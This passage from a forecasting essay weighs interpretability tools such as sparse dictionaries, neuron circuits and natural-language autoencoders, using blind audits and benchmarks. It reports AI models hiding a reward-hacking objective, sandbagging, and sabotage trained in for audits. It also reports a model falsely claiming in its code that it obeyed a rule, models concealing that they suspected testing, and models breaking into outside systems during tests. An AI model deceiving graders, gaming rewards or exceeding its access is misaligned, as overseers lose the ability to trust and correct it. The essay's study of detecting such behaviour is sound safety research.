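| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Readable neurons don't make explanations short. Reading the largest Gemma model's 286,000 neurons for a single token would take more than three days at one neuron per second. But the number of neurons grew more slowly than the model in all four families, which is a better result than rule extraction achieved. A circuit for one behaviour can also be much smaller, like the 200 neurons for choosing a verb.

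inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 8%, once an expert that runs on every token is included. In two other models with experts, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens among the experts. Whether this is true of the model Goodfire tested is unknown.

All this improves the forecast for circuits but worsens it for sparse dictionaries. Researchers built dictionaries because neurons seemed unreadable, a problem they attributed to superposition. On the verb task, neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made of SAE features, and they needed no dictionary. Shone and Dunlap also report that plain neurons help auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, the kind of discovery dictionaries have been best at.

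### A rival that writes in English

Natural-language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are a more direct threat. Their two halves are a verbalizer, which writes the readouts, and a reconstructor, which turns them back into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them as follows:

1. Start with two copies of the model under study. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where the activation comes from.
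2. Have another AI model summarize many snippets of text. Train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the snippet's activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Without this step, the verbalizer writes nonsense.
3. Insert a new activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word, and let it write a description of up to about 500 tokens.
4. Give the reconstructor only the description, and measure the squared distance between its answer and the real activation.
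5. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors, adjust the reconstructor to make them smaller, and repeat.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the activations' average squared distance from their mean. If the average error is 3 and the average squared distance is 10, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Step 2 alone gives 0.3 to 0.4, about half the final score.

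Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. It had learned, for example, that the reward model supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. AI agents had to work out why the model behaved strangely. Agents with natural-language readouts could do so without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's habits.

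The readouts did not always help either. Agents that could search the text used in the first stage of training found the answer quickly without the readouts, and readouts from a later layer contained no reference to the reward model.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, SAEs and attribution graphs produce complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret, while anyone can read the new method's output. Probes similarly replaced more ambitious tools because they were easier to use for the job at hand.

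### Fluent and false

Explanations that are easy to read can also mislead. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a waiter sent to "the man drinking champagne" will find the right guest even if the glass contains apple juice.

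A good reconstruction score doesn't rule out false claims in a description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers validate released autoencoders on reconstruction, the same quantity they used for training, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) favors judging each claim in a description separately. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text, a substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so deletion is a weak way to catch individual errors. Claims about what a model is thinking are even harder to check than claims about the input text.

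Researchers are working on the problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) tests whether the source text supports each claim. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe extensions that let the method draw on several layers and positions, handle long transcripts better and make fewer false claims. They also find that performance on every auditing task improves early in training but can later decline on some. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, study a related tool that answers questions about activations. The tool doesn't indicate its confidence, but an auditor who can list the possible answers gets better results by having it score each one.

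Because of these weaknesses, dictionaries and circuits still have some use. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 calculated a sum as 491, received 492 from a rigged tool, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The readouts suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph and found that the model had attended more to its own earlier answer than to the tool's.

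Compute also matters, because describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means writing about 5 million tokens, which is around the limit of what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider practical. An SAE or a probe can process far more text. A similar method may eventually compete with circuit analysis. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a version that would describe what happens between two layers, but this work is at an early stage.

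### Unwritten reasoning and new designs

Models increasingly reason without writing the steps down. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. Its written reasoning contained nothing unusual, but the readouts described an attempt to mislead whoever graded the task. On 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, readouts showed signs in more than 5% of transcripts that the model suspected it was being tested. On seven of those ten, it never wrote that suspicion down.

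More of the reasoning now takes place inside the network, where a circuit has to explain it. This makes tools that read activations more valuable, which should increase their adoption, but it also makes a faithful account harder to produce.

A change in model architecture could do more damage. Attribution graphs rely on the structure of transformers, and methods for extracting automata from recurrent networks did not carry over when transformers replaced those networks. In August 2026, Newsroom America summarized a report on start-ups, such as Liquid AI and Pathway, that are developing alternatives to transformers. Testingthewaters expects some of the neuron findings to transfer to the labs' secret designs, at least until fully recurrent models become the norm. Little evidence suggests this will happen by 2028, so it should lower the forecast only slightly.

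### Can a short account keep the rare cases?

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt in AI Frontiers that a paragraph could replace terabytes of weights without losing the rare cases, a concern that would apply to any explanation method. A paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so the model would have to shrink by a factor of more than a billion. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably have been far simpler. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, somebody would have solved the problem ages ago.

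The length of an explanation depends on the language it uses. For example, "at least 10 of these 20" replaces 184,756 separate rules without losing any information. But people may not understand the more compact language. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes an experiment in which Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters learn ideas from the program AlphaZero by solving puzzles, without any verbal explanation. They got better at the puzzles, though it is hard to say how fully they understood the ideas.

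A common reply is that nobody needs a complete explanation of the model. The question of why Opus reported 491 has a short answer, however big the model is. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a real help alongside other techniques. That means catching about 81% of them overall. If a harmful plan involves three concepts and the misses are independent, an overseer would notice at least one concept 99% of the time, which is enough to raise an alarm, but would see all three only 53% of the time. In practice the misses are unlikely to be independent, because dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts.

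The reply works well for adoption but less well for prediction. The prediction proposition requires a circuit account to succeed on most prompts and to beat a person who sees only the prompt. An account that ignored rare cases could meet the first requirement. But the person will also do well on ordinary prompts, so the account would have to outperform them on the unusual ones, which a short account leaves out.

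A forecaster should avoid counting this argument twice. It applied to rule extraction as much as to circuits, and it may be why the record on faithful accounts is poor. If so, the base rate already includes it.

### Which way each proposition moves

These differences should raise the forecast for adoption. Labs have a stronger reason to look inside their models when the models reason without writing it down, and AI agents make the results less tedious to read. Natural-language readouts will probably take over much of the work that SAEs do now, but auditors will still need ways to check those readouts, and the proposition requires only one reported use by one leading lab. A circuit made of neurons would also count, so the proposition could come true even if labs stop using dictionaries.

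Comparison with other methods lowers the forecast. A dictionary or circuit method now has to beat natural-language readouts as well as probes and prompting, and SAEs have already done worse than readouts in the kind of audit that should have suited them. The equal-budget rule helps dictionaries and circuits a little, because readouts take so much compute. Neuron circuits might have a better chance than dictionaries, but plain neurons have so far usually done worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

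These differences raise the forecast slightly, from a low starting point. Readable neurons help name a network's parts, and AI agents can work through long explanations without tiring, which addresses two causes of past failure. But models now do more of their reasoning internally, and the number of neurons that matter keeps growing with model size. The increase would be larger if the neuron results had already held up on jailbreaks and other unusual inputs, or if the deadline were later than 2028.

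## Which observations would change the forecast, and by how much?

The three propositions stay open until the end of 2028, but evidence about them will arrive well before then. How far that evidence should move a forecast depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the proposition is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the proposition is false.

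### Updating from 17%

Laplace's rule gave a 17% chance of a faithful account after four failures in four cases. Suppose an outside group then reports that circuits helped it predict a frontier model's behaviour in one narrow area. If such a report has a 40% chance of appearing when circuits can give a faithful account, and a 10% chance when they can't, the likelihood ratio is 4.

Of 600 methods with these prospects, 100 would succeed and 500 would fail. If the report appears for 40 of the successes and 50 of the failures, 40 of the 90 methods with a report succeed, or 44%. Odds make the calculation shorter. A probability of 17% is odds of 1 to 5. The report is four times as likely for a success as for a failure, so it raises the odds to 4 to 5, and 4 / (4 + 5) is 44%. An observation half as likely for a success as for a failure would instead lower the odds to 1 to 10, or 9%.

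If researchers look for such a result and nobody reports one, that is weaker evidence than a reported result. The ratio is 60% / 90%, so the estimate falls only to 12%.

Two independent observations with a ratio of 4 would raise the estimate to 76%. But a second report from the same lab, with the same tool and similar prompts, may have a ratio close to 1, because it would probably have appeared either way.

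All the ratios here and below are illustrations. Nobody has measured them, and a reader who disagrees can substitute others and redo the arithmetic.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Blind audits are the strongest test available. One group plants a fault in a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. The group that planted the fault knows the right answer, the teams looking for it can't pick flattering examples, and some of them can work without the tool under test for comparison.

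*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes such an audit from 2025. It used the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that AI agents later investigated with natural-language readouts. The organisers trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The organisers also trained it to hide that aim.

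The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model knew about the supposed errors.

| Team | Access | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model, training data, no SAEs | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Over 14, without success | Over 70 |

Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which SAE features activated. One feature concerned biases in reward models, and the texts that activated it included the invented documents. Team 3 made the model begin its replies with a supposed private note about what it should not mention. After hundreds of samples, the team noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study, which gave it search terms for the training data.

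The organisers had planned only one team with SAEs. They split it in two after one researcher had found the answer in 90 minutes, before most of the team's members in California were awake. The fairer comparison is therefore 1.5 and 31 researcher-hours with SAEs against 10 without, which shows no clear advantage for SAEs. Marks and colleagues add that searching the training data by meaning would have found the same documents, although some other ways of using SAEs did better than that search.

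All three successful teams relied on the training data, where about one document in 10,000 was invented. Later work suggests that the SAEs did too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite a study in which AI auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. Anthropic reports that in the group's own test, without access to the training data, auditors with natural-language readouts found the hidden motive 12 to 15% of the time, and auditors with other tools less than 3%. That is a poor result for dictionaries, because a real fault may not come from any document an auditor could find.

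Four teams of different sizes can't settle much. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released an open copy of the model for testing audit tools, so outside groups can now repeat the exercise.

### Internal tools against ordinary questions

Two benchmarks from 2026 use AI agents instead of the handful of human teams, and test many more models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Combining two ways of teaching each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess gave 56 models. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Each tool had 16 runs on every model,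 or 896 runs per tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool had no access to activations and used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model, and steering the target towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%. Internal tools did help on the easiest group, models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.

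Part of the failure comes from the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced good evidence when tested alone could still fail to help, because the agent seldom used them, couldn't separate signal from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into the right guess. A stronger agent might get more out of an SAE, though it would probably also ask better questions.

If a model will reveal its secret to anyone who asks properly, a tool for inspecting its internals may appear to work when the agent using it has only asked good questions. To address this problem, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes/no decisions about cases described by ten facts. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of those facts. For example, a model might break a safety rule only when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated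 risk was above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a confident false one.

An agent saw the model's answers to ten cases, plus one tool's output on those cases, and wrote a rule that another AI model applied to the remaining 90. Every tool was thus limited to the same number of questions. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them did at least as well as every internal tool. When they didn't, gradient methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and RelP, which developed from the old saliency methods, helped most. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

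Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to gradients reflecting which facts affected the decision, while the other tools' output mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and what their values were, whether or not the model used them. Elazar and colleagues found the same weakness in probes.

They also prove a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information the tool provides about the model's answer beyond what the agent already has from the sample answers, any explanation and the new case itself. It is measured in nats, and a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. A gain of 10 percentage points needs at least 0.02 nats. If the model has already explained its rule completely, I is zero and no tool can help, so testing a tool on such a model can't show that it is valuable.

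The rules were artificial, the model had 2 billion parameters, and the dictionaries came from the original model rather than the altered copies. Even so, a method that could predict frontier models should usually be able to handle a four-step rule. If this failure is twice as likely for a method that will never give a faithful account as for one that will, it lowers the forecast from 17% to 9%. *AuditBench* shouldn't halve the odds again, because it also relied on ready-made dictionaries used in a standard way.

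### Planted faults and real ones

A tool that finds planted faults may miss natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores tools by how much they help an agent predict a model's behaviour, and warns that results can depend heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute audited models for sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Probes and SAEs were useful but fragile, and they missed some cases. The models showed their hidden abilities only when given a password, and real sandbagging might not work that way. Anthropic has since run a blind audit on three models trained to sabotage the company in its internal work while generally behaving normally elsewhere. These models are closer to what labs fear, though nobody trained them to evade the audit.

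Recent real faults were found in transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three, and staff found the fourth in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

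An SAE would have added little to that search, because an attack on a real website leaves a written record. It would be much more impressive if investigators used a dictionary or circuit to find a fault that leaves no such record, then confirmed it by other means.

### How much weight do the tools bear?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight main claims to argue that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four arguments support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of the training these models received, and the alignment assessment. Dictionaries and circuits belong mainly in the alignment assessment, so they support only part of the case for one of the eight claims.

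Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on behalf of the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

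The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it redacted nothing and their conclusions did not change. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Forecasters should therefore be cautious about published descriptions of monitoring tools.

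METR's conclusion would probably be the same without the report's SAE and circuit findings. That may change because limited capability becomes a weaker argument for low risk with each new model. Labs will then need better evidence about their models' internal reasoning, or have to report a higher risk. If a reviewer wrote that the risk rating depended on a dictionary or circuit result, that would change the forecast far more than another mention of these methods in a system card.

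### Eight indicators

The indicators in the table should be checked at the end of 2027, a year before the propositions resolve. Each ratio applies to the proposition named in its row. "Missed" means somebody ran the test and the method fell short. If nobody ran it, the ratio should be closer to 1.

| Indicator | Threshold | Where it stands in December 2026 | Proposition | Ratio if met | Ratio if missed |
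|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins over both probes and prompting at equal budget | A quarter of tasks named in advance, on a frontier model | SAE probes chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with no average gain | Comparison | 5 | 0.6 |
| Reconstruction loss as models grow | A frontier model running on reconstructions matches one trained with half its compute | 10% of the compute, for GPT-4 in 2024 | Prediction | 3 | 0.8 |
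| Agreement between dictionaries trained twice | 90% of features recur, with similar strengths on the same inputs | Roughly half to two-thirds recur, after a remedy | Prediction | 2 | 0.8 |
| Prediction of behaviour on unseen prompts | 10 points more accurate than an agent without the tool, on behaviour nobody planted | No reliable gain in *Pando* | Prediction | 4 | 0.7 |
| Cost per explained behaviour | One hour of human time, counting failed attempts | About 4 to 8 hours on Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prediction | 2 | 0.6 |
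| Faults the method found first and other evidence confirmed | Two in frontier models within a year | One clear case for readouts, none for dictionaries or circuits | Adoption | 3 | 0.8 |
| Weight in published risk reports | A lab or reviewer states that the risk rating depends on the method | METR's agreement rests mainly on limited capability | Adoption | 4 | 0.8 |
| Continued use across model generations | Named in the system cards of two successive top public models from one lab | Named for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, unclear for Mythos 5.2 | Adoption | 4 | 0.25 |

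Either meeting or missing the threshold for continued use would change a forecast, and missing it would lower a forecast more than missing any other threshold. The likelihood ratios are based on an assumed 80% chance of meeting the threshold if the adoption proposition comes true and a 20% chance otherwise. Starting from 40%, the middle of the base-rate range for adoption, meeting the threshold would raise the estimate to 73% and missing it would lower the estimate to 14%.

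The estimate of researcher time per explanation comes from Anthropic's own figures for attribution graphs. A trained researcher needs an hour or two per graph, and about one prompt in four gives satisfying insight, so each success takes four to eight hours if failed attempts take as long as successful ones. AI agents could quickly reduce that time. An explanation should count only if it holds up in an experiment on the model, since otherwise the fastest method would be to make explanations up.

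Nelson and colleagues count a dictionary as identifiable only if separate training runs produce nearly the same features and activate them to nearly the same degree on the same input, ignoring order and sign. Agreement has to be measured on both, because two runs with the same features could still lead an auditor to different explanations of the same input. Even perfect agreement would be modest evidence, because two runs can make the same mistake.

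Comparing methods at equal budgets requires a full account of what each one used. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the main training stage for natural-language readouts took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. For a fair comparison, a rival dictionary should get at least as much compute.

### Signals that carry little information

Appealing examples should barely change the forecast, because a bad method is almost as likely to produce them as a good one. If a new tool has a 95% chance of producing a striking demonstration when it works and a 90% chance when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and seeing the demonstration raises the forecast from 17% to 17.4%. Casper predicted hand-picked demonstrations with at least 80% probability, and saliency maps produced clear pictures of birds even when the network's weights were random.

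Researchers choose the number of features in a dictionary, and many of those features may be dead. Nelson and colleagues also point to evidence that dictionaries often hold both a direction and its near opposite, so a dictionary may represent fewer concepts than it has working features.

Paper counts mostly track funding and fashion. Rule extraction produced dozens of methods that suited only shallow networks.

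Small gains on benchmarks can be just noise. Chanin reran SAEBench's tests on one unchanged SAE to measure how much the scores varied. On the most reliable test, two single-run scores had to differ by about 0.008 to be distinguishable from noise. On a test of whether deleting features damages only the intended concept, they had to differ by 0.083. The average score on that test was 0.094, so a new design could score 50% higher without being any better.

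### Why a date works better than "the next paper"

Forecasting whether a paper on sparse dictionaries will contain a convincing win by a fixed date avoids several problems with forecasting whether "the next paper" will. Suppose each paper has an independent 10% chance of containing one. The chance of at least one win by the deadline is 19% if labs publish two papers and 65% if they publish ten. A forecast about "the next paper" stays at 10% in both cases, although the field that publishes ten is progressing much faster. Labs can also hold a paper back until it contains a success, and if they stop publishing, the forecast never resolves.

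The forecaster must also decide how to interpret a lack of published results. The comparison and prediction propositions resolve "no" if nobody publishes a successful test by the end of 2028, but the forecaster should record whether researchers tried and failed or never tried. A failed attempt should lower the estimate for the next deadline much more than no attempt.

Forecasters also need to decide in advance which methods count. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a hybrid that passes an activation through a sparse set of learned concepts, then answers questions about it in English. If such a tool wins a blind audit in 2028, supporters of dictionaries and of readouts will both claim the victory. A workable rule is to remove the sparse part, repeat the audit, and credit dictionaries only if the result gets worse.
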